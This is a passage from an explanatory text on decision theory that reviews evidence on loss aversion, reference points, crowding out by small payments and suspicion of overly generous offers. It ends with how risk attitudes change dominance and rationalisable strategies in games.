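That $101 answer can also produce several values of λ, depending on the model. If value is linear on each side of the reference point and people use true probabilities, λ is 101/50, or 2.02. Allowing for the exponent of 0.88 reduces it to 1.86, and including the decision weights as well reduces it to 1.72. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of loss aversion even if their participants make identical choices.

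Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is clear evidence of loss aversion in this literature, although the mean is a little lower than Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25.

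The individual estimates spread far beyond that narrow interval. In a working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) report values from 0.04 to 23.46. After they removed duplicates, the median was 1.69, and 94% of the estimates were above 1. A study's estimate depends heavily on how it summarises its participants, because a few extremely loss-averse people can greatly raise the mean. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

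Definitions of λ differ too, and Brown and colleagues list six in an online appendix. Some compare the value of losing $1 with that of gaining $1, while others compare the slopes of the curve just below and just above the reference point. If gains and losses have different exponents, λ can depend on the unit of currency. Suppose gaining x dollars has a value of x^0.8 and losing x dollars has a value of −2x^0.9. Losing a dollar then matters twice as much as gaining one, but losing a cent matters only 1.26 times as much. Even so, the differences in study design that the researchers recorded explained only about 14% of the variation between estimates.

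Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find loss aversion, in which case small, imprecise studies will tend to appear only when their estimates happen to be high. Brown and colleagues found many high estimates among the imprecise ones and hardly any low ones. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because λ can be 20 but cannot be below zero. A cluster of very precise estimates near 1 looks more worrying, since it could mean that the true value is about 1 and that journals select for higher ones. Brown and colleagues think the cluster is a statistical artefact, because it appears only in studies that report their own standard errors, and editors would have no reason to select for high estimates only among those studies.

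They also compared published and unpublished work. Estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, at roughly 1.7, but with only 20 such papers the difference could be due to chance. Publication bias may therefore have inflated the average somewhat, but these tests give little reason to think it explains all of the measured loss aversion.

The choice of studies and model may matter more. In 2018, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted the same version of prospect theory to the original data from 17 articles and found an average λ of only 1.31.

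### Repeating the 1979 choices

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, tested whether people still typically made the choices that inspired the theory. They put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and the sums. Participants in the original 1979 study had shown a clear preference on 16 of these questions. When the researchers pooled the countries, they found the same preference on 15 of the 16, although most of the effects were smaller.

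The 1979 argument depended on comparing answers to related questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons also replicated. The exception tested the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. That comparison replicated in only 16% of the countries, because participants were about evenly split on both questions.

Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices and expected utility for about 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory, which can accommodate any choice that fits expected utility and many that don't. The replication also did not test loss aversion. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options and cannot affect which one is better, so measuring λ requires gambles with both gains and losses. Ruggeri and colleagues say that their results do not resolve every criticism of loss aversion.

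### Do losses matter more than gains?

*The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not generally have more impact than gains. Gal's Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* argued that price rises affect consumers' behaviour no more than price cuts do.

Status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, could also explain apparent loss aversion. Someone who refuses a coin toss avoids both a possible loss and a change. The same ambiguity affects experiments in which people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, replied that Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion, although they thought the overall message was worthwhile. They accepted that loss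 aversion is less universal than people usually assume, but pointed out that many people refuse risky bets even on very favourable terms.

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered the critics with data from 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In one study, 360 car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland considered coin tosses that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. The researchers calculated each buyer's λ by dividing €6 by the smallest loss the buyer refused, so someone who risked €2 but not €3 had a λ of 2. Across the studies, people with more knowledge and experience of the subject were less loss averse, but people at every level of knowledge were loss averse on average. Buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about that feature but not about others, such as comfort.

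Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reproduced the result with the same questions but attributed it to the design. Most of the losses on the list were smaller than the €6 gain, so careless answers tended to look like loss aversion. For another list, which offered a gain of $100 against losses of $10 to $100, they calculated that random answers would give an average λ of 3.47. The losses also grew steadily from one question to the next, which could encourage people to accept only the best bets. When Zeif and Yechiam shuffled the order of the €6 questions, the average λ fell from 1.59 to 1.32.

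They then used lists in which the possible losses ranged equally far above and below the gain, and showed the bets in random order. The table gives the share of people who accepted a bet with an even chance of winning or losing the same sum.

| Sum won or lost | Took the bet |
|---|---|
| $6, hypothetical | 50.7% |
| $6, real | 68.5% |
| $10, hypothetical | 63.8% |
| $20, hypothetical | 49.8% |
| $40, hypothetical | 34.5% |
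| $100, hypothetical | 33.5% |

Average λ was about 0.9 for the hypothetical $6 bets, 1.16 for bets of around $40 and 1.54 for bets of around $100. If these results are right, a single λ cannot describe choices at every stake. Rabin's theorem still rules out ordinary curvature in the utility of wealth as a reason for refusing favourable $100 bets, so something like loss aversion seems to be needed to explain those refusals.

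However, a balanced list may also bias the results. Walasek and Stewart argue that people judge a sum partly by how it ranks among the other sums on offer. If an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a $20 loss is the worst available but a $20 gain is only in the middle of the range, so a 50-50 bet to win or lose $20 looks bad. Swapping the ranges makes the same bet look good. By this logic, lists with smaller losses than gains push λ above 1, and balanced lists push it towards 1.

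People who have seen only one bet can't compare it with others on a list. In the shuffled version of Mrkva and colleagues' task, 53% of those who saw the even $6 bet first accepted it, compared with 22.8% of all participants who answered the same question. The first group was small, but the result suggests that most of the loss aversion in that task came from the list.

Loss aversion also varies from person to person. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) measured it with real money in three representative surveys of Americans, with 3,000 people in total. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly with students, had classed 70–90% of people as loss averse. In the new surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain the difference. But in the meta-analysis,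 samples of the general population had higher values of λ than student samples, so the question isn't settled. An analyst who gives every player a λ of 2 will probably misdescribe many of them, especially if the stakes are small.

### Where the reference point lies

In prospect theory, people first frame their options by deciding what counts as a gain or a loss, and then value them. Tversky and Kahneman gave equations for valuation but acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing. Framing is the least constrained part of the theory, because moving the reference point can reverse the theory's predictions.

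Suppose someone has just received $50 and can keep it or stake it on the coin toss, ending up with either nothing or $150. The table applies the 1992 parameters to this choice with four different reference points.

| Reference point | Value of keeping $50 | Value of the toss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0, from before the gift | 31.3 | 34.6 | Toss |
| $50, the status quo | 0 | −7.7 | Keep |
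| $100, an expected sum | −70.4 | −45.6 | Toss |
| $150, a goal | −129.5 | −84.0 | Toss |

The person keeps the $50 if they already think of it as theirs. If they haven't got used to having it, both options are gains, and the toss is slightly better. If they were expecting or aiming for more, keeping the $50 means accepting a certain loss, so they gamble. The theory can explain either choice if the analyst picks the reference point after seeing the choice.

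The status quo is the usual choice of reference point, but it can be ambiguous even in a simple experiment. Zeif and Yechiam gave participants $8 before the real-money bets so that nobody could end up owing money. Anyone who did not yet regard the $8 as their own would have seen no losses, so their choices would reveal little about λ. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), a reply to Gal and Rucker's paper of the same name, Higgins and Liberman argue that the status quo isn't always neutral and that people may use several reference points at once.

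The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. An employee who expected a $1,000 bonus and receives $500 may be disappointed, despite being richer than before. Someone who was unsure what to expect compares the result with each result they thought possible, weighting each comparison by that result's probability. Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that expectations are realistic, so a person who plans to gamble expects the possible results of that gamble. This assumption prevents analysts from choosing whatever reference point fits the data.

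Planning to make a choice can then make it the better choice. Suppose the toss would turn the $50 into $140 or nothing. In a simple version of the theory, each dollar has a value of 1 in itself. Each dollar more than expected adds another 1, and each dollar less than expected subtracts 3.

- If the person planned to keep the $50, keeping it is worth 50. The toss pays $70 on average, adds ½ × 90 for the possible gain and subtracts ½ × 3 × 50 for the possible loss. It is worth 70 + 45 − 75 = 40, so they keep the money.
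- If the person planned to toss, they compare the $50 with an even chance of $140 or nothing. Keeping it is worth 50 + ½ × 50 − ½ × 3 × 90 = −60. Comparing the toss with the same expectation gives 70 + ¼ × 140 − ¼ × 3 × 140 = 0, so they toss.

Kőszegi and Rabin call such a self-consistent plan a personal equilibrium. When there are several, they suggest that people choose the one that is best overall, which here means planning to keep the $50. The theory is hard to apply because researchers can rarely observe expectations directly or know how quickly they change. Frank's decision to gamble makes sense if he still expected a large prize, but not if he had adjusted to having only two briefcases left.

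A reference point can be a goal that differs from both the status quo and what a person expects. Mrkva and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer, who found loss aversion in the putting of professional golfers, including Tiger Woods. The reference point was par, the standard number of strokes for a hole. Golfers putted more accurately when a miss would leave them over par than when they were trying to beat it. Reference points for money are usually harder to identify because most people don't have a published target for how much they hope to win.

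Most studies assume where the reference point is. About three-quarters of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis use zero, 12% use the status quo and only 3% use an expectation. Zero is a reasonable assumption when a stranger offers someone a single unexpected bet. In a game with several rounds, earlier results may change what players expect or regard as theirs. The same sum in a payoff table could then be a gain in one round and a loss in the next.

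## When people prefer less money to more

Every valuation described so far rises with the amount of money, so $2 is better than $1 under both Bernoulli's logarithm and prospect theory. In some settings, however, people seem to like a larger sum less than a smaller one, which would make their utility of money non-monotonic. A monetary payoff table would then rank the outcomes in the wrong order, so an analyst couldn't rely on it even to find a dominated action.

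### The one-cent tip

In *The semantic side of decision making*, Medin, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) asked 33 students to imagine that they waited tables and to choose between no tip and a tip of one cent. Twenty-nine chose no tip, explaining that one cent would be mean and insulting. The researchers thought it obvious that people prefer a large tip to none, so they did not test it. If they were right, the value of a tip drops at one cent and recovers at some larger amount.

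A waiter who gets no tip can assume that the customer forgot or is stingy with everyone, but a customer who leaves one cent has evidently thought about the tip and decided to complain.

In the same research, students chose a suitable reward for someone who had helped another person move house, and their answers depended on who was paying whom. The most common answer was money if the helper owned a moving business, a gift or a meal if the helper was a close friend, and nothing if the helper was the other person's son. In another question, students owned a first edition worth $300 and said how much extra a collector would have to pay for it. If the book had once belonged to Adolf Hitler, five of 26 students asked for no extra money and four refused to name a price because they did not want to profit from the sale. If it had come from a local bookstore, one of 25 asked for nothing extra and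 nobody refused.

These are hypothetical answers from small groups at one university, and Holt and Laury's participants were poor at predicting what they would do for real money. But the tip question has each person compare two sums directly, which most later experiments don't.

### Small payments for work

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, tested whether a small payment can make people work less. At the University of Haifa, 160 students tried to answer 50 questions that depended more on effort than on knowledge. All received 60 shekels for coming. One group of 40 got nothing more, while the other three groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Their 1998 working paper lists every participant's result.

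| Pay per correct answer | Average score | Students who scored below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

At 0.1 shekel per answer, a perfect score would have added only 5 shekels to the 60. Students paid this rate did worse than students with no extra pay, and much of the gap came from people who hardly tried. Among those who scored at least 16, the average was 33.1 without extra pay and 30.7 with 0.1 shekel per answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

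The second experiment took place on one of Israel's donation days, when high-school students go door to door collecting for charity. Gneezy and Rustichini compared three groups of 30 pairs of students.

| Pay | Average collected | Pairs who collected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 239 shekels | 3 |
| 1% of the collection | 154 shekels | 9 |
| 10% of the collection | 219 shekels | 2 |

The evidence that tiny payments do worse than no payment is fairly weak in each experiment. If pay made no difference, gaps this large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time in the quiz and 10% in the collection. The dip is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both experiments. The evidence that 1 shekel works better than 0.1 is much stronger.

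Gneezy and Rustichini also tested whether people foresee the dip. They made 53 other students "principals", who would each earn 1 shekel for every correct answer from a student taking the quiz. A principal could keep the whole shekel or promise the student 0.1 of it, and 46 promised the 0.1. With the average scores above, a principal who paid would earn 0.9 × 23.1 = 20.8 shekels, and one who didn't would earn 28.4. In the donation experiment, 25 principals were due to receive 5% of what a pair collected. Nineteen gave up a fifth of that share to be matched with a pair paid 1% of its collections, which left them with about 6 shekels on average instead of 12.

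This is a game in which one player, the principal, sets the pay and the other chooses how hard to work. An analyst who assumed that more pay always means more effort could easily give the principals the same bad advice. Paying out a tenth of the shekel is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 11%, and in Haifa the score fell.

### Repeating the small-payment experiments

Tiny payments do not always backfire. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) recruited 9,800 people online, split them into 18 groups of more than 500, and paid each person a flat $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. One group could earn an extra cent for every 1,000 points, or roughly two cents for the whole task. This group scored 24% more than people with no bonus, and a group offered ten times that rate scored 33% more than people with no bonus.

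208 academic experts had predicted how each group would do before they knew this result. On average, they expected the tiny bonus to cause crowding out of 12%, meaning that pay would displace some other reason for doing the work, such as enjoyment or a sense of duty. This prediction was their largest error. A principal who gave up a tenth of the proceeds would have made the right choice with these workers.

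The two tasks differ in ways that could matter. In a later version of *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge that pressing keys may not be rewarding in itself, in which case a bonus has little enjoyment to displace. Their participants were also used to doing small online tasks for money. Even the group without a bonus read that their score would not affect their payment, so everyone was thinking about money from the start.

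*Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash* (Imada, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated an influential 2004 experiment by James Heyman and Dan Ariely. The original article had statistical errors, and the journal has published an expression of concern about it. In the new studies, participants imagined someone looking for help loading a sofa into a van and rated, from 1 to 11, how likely the average person was to help. In one study, each of 2,203 Americans saw a single offer. In another, 999 British participants saw all the offers, starting with the one that did not mention payment.

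| Offer | Each person saw one offer | Each person saw every offer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of payment | 6.15 | 5.15 |
| 50 cents | 3.63 | 5.35 |
| Candy bar | 5.14 | 5.63 |
| $5 | 7.15 | 7.98 |
| Chocolates worth more than the candy bar | 6.31 | 6.77 |

When each person saw only one offer, 50 cents scored 0.90 standard deviations below no payment, a large gap for a psychology experiment. The candy bar also scored below no payment, so the effect was not limited to cash. When each person saw every offer, 50 cents scored slightly above no payment (0.11 standard deviations).

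Imada and colleagues suggest that people who saw all the offers used the unpaid one as a baseline and noticed that 50 cents was more. They may also have guessed that the researchers expected rewards to help. Either way, the large dip comes from comparing different people's reactions to different situations, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose nothing over 50 cents. In a game, it matters whether players can see all the sums. A player studying a payoff table can compare them, but someone who receives an unexpected offer of 50 cents has only that offer to interpret.

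Seeing the alternatives doesn't always remove the effect, as the one-cent tip shows. Some dips also appear when the same people make real decisions with and without pay. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026) offered 31 people a donation of up to $20 to a charity of their choice for accepting an uncomfortable electric shock. In one phase the participants got nothing for themselves, and in the other they could also earn between $0 and $10. A $10 payment made people more willing to accept the shock, but a $2 payment sometimes made no difference or made them less willing. Higher pay also made people respond less to an extra $4 for the charity.

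Some offers in the paid phase included a personal payment of $0, which made them identical to unpaid-phase offers with the same shock and donation. People were still generally less willing to accept the $0 offers. The difference was most noticeable among those who did the paid phase first, but Steward and colleagues treat this effect of order as only suggestive because there were so few participants.

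Other evidence on charity also points to crowding out. In 2017 Matthew Chao published a study of incentives that discourage giving. FORRT's replication database entry, *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, lists one attempt to replicate the study, which succeeded.

Across the wider literature, financial incentives have little average effect on performance. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,568 estimates from 44 economics articles, expressing each as a partial correlation between pay and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After correction for publication bias, the correlation was close to zero in field experiments, whatever the size of the reward. In laboratory experiments it was 0.07, which is statistically significant but very small. An average near zero could include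 some people who work harder for money and others whom it discourages. Still, it suggests that small payments failing to improve performance is not unusual, and that an actual fall in performance needs a special explanation.

### Offers that look too generous

Extra money can also make an offer less attractive. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In the first, a student with a box of cookies approached people sitting alone on a university campus. He said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends, and offered some people a cookie and others a cookie plus $2 for eating it. Of those offered only a cookie, 39.4% ate one, compared with 20.5% of those also offered $2. Many people told him afterwards that they thought something was wrong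 with the cookies.

The other nine experiments used imaginary situations. People were less willing to eat a stranger's ice cream, let a visitor into their building or accept a ride home from the airport if the stranger also offered $100. The most common worries were poison, robbery and kidnapping. Vonasch and colleagues call such imagined drawbacks phantom costs, though people may be right to suspect them.

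The effect appeared across a wide range of wages. Participants imagined that they were construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour, and rated from −10 to +10 whether they would take a job. Their interest increased up to about $35 an hour and then declined. Their rating was 4.09 at $15 an hour and 0.58 at $960. In Iran, 505 people considered a cleaning job that normally paid 5,000 toman an hour. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness was 2.01 at half the normal wage, 5.01 at the normal wage, 5.67 at twice that wage and 4.50 at 20 times that wage. The statistical analysis treats the five Iranian ratings as coming from the same people. If they did, the decline persisted even when people could compare the wages directly, unlike the one for 50 cents and the sofa.

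According to Vonasch and colleagues, people become suspicious when someone they expect to be self-interested makes an offer that seems to go against that person's own interests, and nothing else explains it. A good reason should therefore reduce the suspicion. They tested this with a woman who recommends a path in a park and offers $20 to anyone who walks down it, and with a flight that costs $15 when similar ones cost over $200. One version of each includes a reason. The woman explains that she is on a game show and will win if people take the path, and a guidebook describes the flight's seats as small and uncomfortable.

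| Choice | Ordinary offer | Generous offer, no reason | Generous offer, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down the path (−3 to +3) | 1.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| Take the cheapest flight (−10 to +10) | 5.26 | −1.07 | 1.44 |

The ordinary offers were the path with no payment and a flight for $205. In both cases, people were less willing to accept the more generous offer, and giving a reason for it restored part of their willingness. People were more interested in the $15 flight after learning that the seats were bad, presumably because they had suspected that the low price meant the plane was unsafe.

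Suspicion also depends on who receives the offer and who makes it. Participants who scored high on distrust suspected more hidden drawbacks when a construction job paid $22 an hour instead of $15, but they were no less attracted by the money. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun et al., 2025) reports that people are more suspicious of an unreasonably generous offer when it comes from an agent that acts autonomously.

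Apart from the cookie result, these findings come from ratings of imaginary offers, some of them bizarre. They show that unexplained generosity can make an offer less attractive, but not how often this happens with real wages or prices.

### Four explanations

**People might dislike the money itself.** This would be non-monotonic utility in the strict sense, but there is very little evidence for it. If only the money matters, receiving a cent shouldn't be worse than receiving nothing, because a waiter who dislikes having the cent can throw it away. In Haifa, students worked harder for 1 shekel than for 0.1, and Vonasch and colleagues' participants said higher wages were more exciting. The students who refused to profit from Hitler's book come closest to disliking money, but they objected to where the profit came from.

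**The sum might carry a message.** The waiter can throw away the cent but still knows that the customer left it. This also explains why a friend who helps with a move may welcome dinner but not cash. In an example from Gneezy and Rustichini, a professor who is given a smaller office may feel worse with $200 a month in compensation than with none. The message can also be about what kind of activity this is. According to Dessi and Rustichini (2011), Gneezy and Rustichini favour the interpretation that students treat the payment rule as a signal from the experimenter about the purpose of the quiz. This fits the electric shock experiment well. People behaved differently in a setting where pay was a possibility, even when the personal payment was $0 in both phases and there was no money to dislike.

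**The sum might signal a hidden cost.** People worry about later harm, such as getting ill from the cookie. The cent insults the waiter but doesn't put him at risk, so an explanation would not make it any safer. An explanation did help with the flight and the park path, which supports the hidden-cost account of those choices. Hidden costs might also explain why some small payments fail. The economist David Huffman notes that many accounts of crowding out assume workers infer something their employer knows from an offer of pay, such as how enjoyable the task is. Generous offers can also have a cost that is neither hidden nor insulting. In Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*, the psychologist Rachel McCloy suggests that people may not want to be in the giver's debt.

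**Pay might change effort without changing how much people want money**, so effort is a poor measure of that preference. The students in Haifa never chose between earning 0.1 shekel per answer and earning nothing, and a student who answers fewer questions may still want the money.

DellaVigna and Pope's model shows how a small payment can reduce effort. Each unit of effort brings a payment p and a non-monetary reward s, such as enjoyment or a sense of duty. People work until the cost of another unit equals s + p, so if the total cost of effort e is e²/2, they choose e = s + p. Suppose s is 3 without pay, but any offer of money reduces it to 2.5. Effort is then 3 with no pay, 2.6 when p is 0.1 and 3.5 when p is 1, the same order as the scores in Haifa. Money has the same positive value throughout, and the small payment reduces effort only because s falls by 0.5, which is more than the payment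 of 0.1. If s does not fall, as seems to have been the case in the key-pressing task, even a tiny payment increases effort.

The Haifa results don't show why s would fall. The students may have felt insulted, or they may have started to see the quiz as a job that paid too little. A person can also turn down a small share of a sum because someone else would get much more, which is a reaction to how the money is divided rather than to the amount.

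### Describing outcomes more fully

If the outcome of a tip includes both the amount and the message it sends, a waiter's utility rises with the amount when the message is held constant. Suppose a waiter values money in proportion to its amount and finds an insult as bad as losing $2. Finding a cent on the floor is worth $0.01, while receiving it as an insulting tip is worth −$1.99. An equally insulting two-cent tip is worth −$1.98. The waiter prefers no tip to a one-cent tip only because the customer can't leave the cent without also sending the insult. A payoff table that lists the tip as "$0.01" therefore omits most of its effect on the waiter's utility.

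Hidden costs affect the probabilities of outcomes without requiring any change to their utilities. Suppose someone is risk neutral, values a cookie at $1 and considers food poisoning as bad as losing $100. If they think a free cookie has a 0.5% chance of making them ill, eating it is worth $1 − $0.50 = $0.50. If being offered $2 to eat it raises their estimate to 5%, accepting is worth $1 + $2 − $5 = −$2, so they refuse. The $2 makes the offer worse whenever it raises the estimated risk by more than two percentage points. They still prefer more money to less, and would take the $2 if they knew the cookie was safe.

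The experiments only partly support this repair. Even when given a reason for the offer, people liked the $20 path less than the unpaid one and the $15 flight less than the $205 one. This doesn't show that people dislike money, because some suspicion remained in both cases and the $15 flight's uncomfortable seats are a real drawback. But explaining an offer has not yet fully restored the preference for more money.

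Medin and colleagues accept that utility theory can accommodate all their results, since one can always assign a separate utility to each combination of sum, giver and meaning. But they worry that a theory stretched this far would explain very little. They give an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a doctor has one dose of medicine that has a 95% chance of curing one patient or a 90% chance of curing another. The doctor may prefer to toss a coin, even though the first patient is more likely to be cured. This preference violates the axioms of utility theory, because a mixture of two options should not be better than the best of them. The theory can be rescued by assuming that the doctor gets utility from not having to condemn a particular patient, but Medin and colleagues object that adding such assumptions means "robbing utility theories of much of their power".

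The objection is strongest when the only evidence for an insult or a hidden drawback is the choice it is supposed to explain. If an economist adds an insult to the payoffs whenever someone refuses money, no refusal can count against the theory. Tests of game theory face the same problem. Vonasch and colleagues avoided it by asking people about their suspicions separately and by showing that giving a reason for the offer reduced both the suspicion and the refusals. A similar test is possible for the one-cent tip. If waiters mind the tip because it is an insult, they should stop minding when they learn that the cent fell out of the customer's pocket.

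## Which predictions survive a change in the utility function

Some predictions depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so they hold for all players who prefer more money to less. Most players in most games presumably do, and their utility functions differ only in curvature. Curvature can change predictions that require a player to compare a gamble with a sure sum, or a gain today with losses later. A waiter who would rather have no tip than one cent ranks the two sums in the opposite order from their size, so even predictions that depend only on rankings can change.

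### Predictions that need only a ranking

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first sum in each cell is Ann's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Ann defects** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets $1 by defecting and $0 by cooperating. In both cases the sums are certain, so any utility function that rises with money ranks the larger one higher. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating whether her utility function is linear, concave like a square root, or has both concave and convex sections like Markowitz's.

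Pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises, survive for the same reason. They only require each player to get the largest sum available given what the other does. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) proves that strictly increasing transformations of the payoffs preserve these equilibria, along with each player's best pure responses and the dominance of one pure strategy over another. Each player can have a different transformation, so the result holds even if Ann is cautious and Ben is reckless.

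The utility curve must keep rising. If neither player values money beyond $3, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation also becomes an equilibrium.

An analyst could even replace the numbers with each player's ranking of the outcomes, but a ranking does not show how players will compare gambles, and games like Ann and Ben's coin-matching game have no pure-strategy equilibrium. According to *Nash without Numbers* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer conjectured that defining mixed equilibria "cannot be done without access to cardinal utilities", which are utilities whose differences have meaning. The paper tries to define them without cardinal utilities, using ideas from the theory of collective choice. *Representing Strategic Games and Their Equilibria in Many-Valued Logics* (2016) notes that with numerical utilities, mixed equilibria survive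 changes of zero and unit, u → a + bu. Bending the utility curve can change the mixing probabilities.

Even a pure-strategy prediction can fail if the game includes a chance move. Suppose Ann chooses between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and Ben's action affects neither. An analyst who enters the toss's average payoff, $50, in the table will conclude that the toss dominates the $40. If Ann has square-root utility, the $40 dominates the toss. Entering the toss's certainty equivalent instead of its average corrects the table, but only for players with the same utility curve as Ann.

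Uncertainty about an opponent works like a chance move. Ann may not know whether a rival business is weak or strong. Entering its market would earn her $100 if it is weak and nothing if it is strong. Liu (2026) points out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* that the standard model of such games treats players as risk neutral about this uncertainty. If the payoffs are in money, that assumption can change Ann's best action even when the rival never randomises.

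### Betting on a match

Whether a mixed strategy dominates another strategy can also depend on the curvature of the utility function. Gafarov and Salcedo (2014) illustrate this in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* with a bet on the winner of the World Cup. In the version below, the player can back either team or take a sure $0.60.

| | Team A wins | Team B wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Back team A** | $2 | $0 |
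| **Back team B** | $0 | $2 |
| **Abstain** | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Neither bet dominates abstaining, because each pays nothing if the wrong team wins. But tossing a coin to decide which team to back gives an even chance of $2 whichever team wins, for an expected value of $1. For a risk-neutral player, the coin toss beats abstaining in both columns, so abstaining is strictly dominated and, in theory, such a player should never do it.

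For a player with square-root utility, the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × √2 ≈ 0.707, and abstaining has a utility of √0.6 ≈ 0.775, so the coin toss no longer dominates abstaining. The toss gives the player the same odds whichever team wins, but it can also leave the player with nothing.

Setting 0.6^(1−r) equal to ½ × 2^(1−r) gives the minimum risk aversion needed, r ≈ 0.42. Roughly 40% of Holt and Laury's participants were at least this risk averse at low stakes, and about 62% were when the stakes were 20 times higher. If those estimates carry over to bets like this one, "nobody abstains" is a poor prediction even for players who reason perfectly.

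The threshold depends only on how the sure sum compares with the prize:

| Sure sum as a share of the prize | Lowest r at which abstaining is undominated |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.85 |

A mixture dominates an action exactly when no belief about what will happen makes that action a best choice. One of the teams must have at least a 50% chance of winning, so a risk-neutral player always has a bet worth at least $1 on average. A player with square-root utility abstains if team A's chance of winning is between about 45% and 55%, and otherwise bets.

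### Why risk aversion weakens predictions

Game theorists find the rationalisable strategies in a game by deleting every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the opponents, then repeating this in the smaller game that remains until there is nothing left to delete. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, proved that the set of rationalisable strategies grows or stays the same when a concave transformation of the players' utilities makes them more risk averse, and shrinks or stays the same when a convex one makes them more risk seeking. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the set stays the same.

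The core of the proof is short. Suppose that a mixture dominates some action for a risk-averse player.

1. Hold the opponents' choices fixed. The action now gives a sure payoff and the mixture gives a gamble, and the player prefers the gamble.
2. Anyone less risk averse must prefer the gamble too, since that is what being less risk averse means.
3. This is true whatever the opponents do, so the same mixture dominates the action for the less risk-averse player.

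More risk aversion can therefore make a dominated action undominated, but never the reverse. The effect builds up in later rounds of elimination, because when the opponents have more strategies left, it is harder for a mixture to outperform the action against all of them.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) proved the result independently in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* and extended it to games with infinitely many actions. They also explain why risk aversion doesn't rule out risky actions. Backing team A is still the best choice for a player who is certain A will win, however cautious that player is. But a more cautious player needs more confidence to back A. A risk-neutral player backs A when its chance of winning is at least 50%, a player with square-root utility needs about 55%, and a player with r = 0.9 needs about 89%. With risk aversion,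 the theory therefore rules out fewer actions, even though risky ones take more confidence to justify.

The theory rules out more strategies for risk-seeking players. If abstaining paid $1.20, it would be undominated for a risk-neutral player, because the coin toss has an expected payoff of only $1. But with the convex utility function u(x) = x², abstaining has a utility of 1.44 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 2, so the coin toss dominates abstaining.

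Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, show that a strictly increasing transformation preserves every undominated action in every game if and only if it is concave. If part of the curve is not concave, there are two sums for which an even chance of either has a higher average utility than the sum halfway between them. They use these sums to build a betting game in which each bet pays the larger sum if it wins and the smaller if it loses, while abstaining pays the halfway sum. Abstaining is undominated in money but dominated in utility. A curve like Friedman and Savage's, with concave and convex stretches, can therefore make some dominated actions undominated in one game and do the reverse in another.

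By the same theorem, a fallback that the payoff table leaves out can only add to the set of dominated actions, because it makes people act as if they were less risk averse. Curello and colleagues conclude that such a fallback cannot explain why someone chooses an action that is dominated under their true utility function. However, unobserved risk aversion could explain why someone abstains in the betting game when the analyst assumes they are risk neutral.

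*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends Weinstein's result to people who make several choices in sequence. It shows that if we can rule out a sequence of actions for one person, we can rule it out for anyone who ranks outcomes the same way but is less risk averse.

### The two extremes

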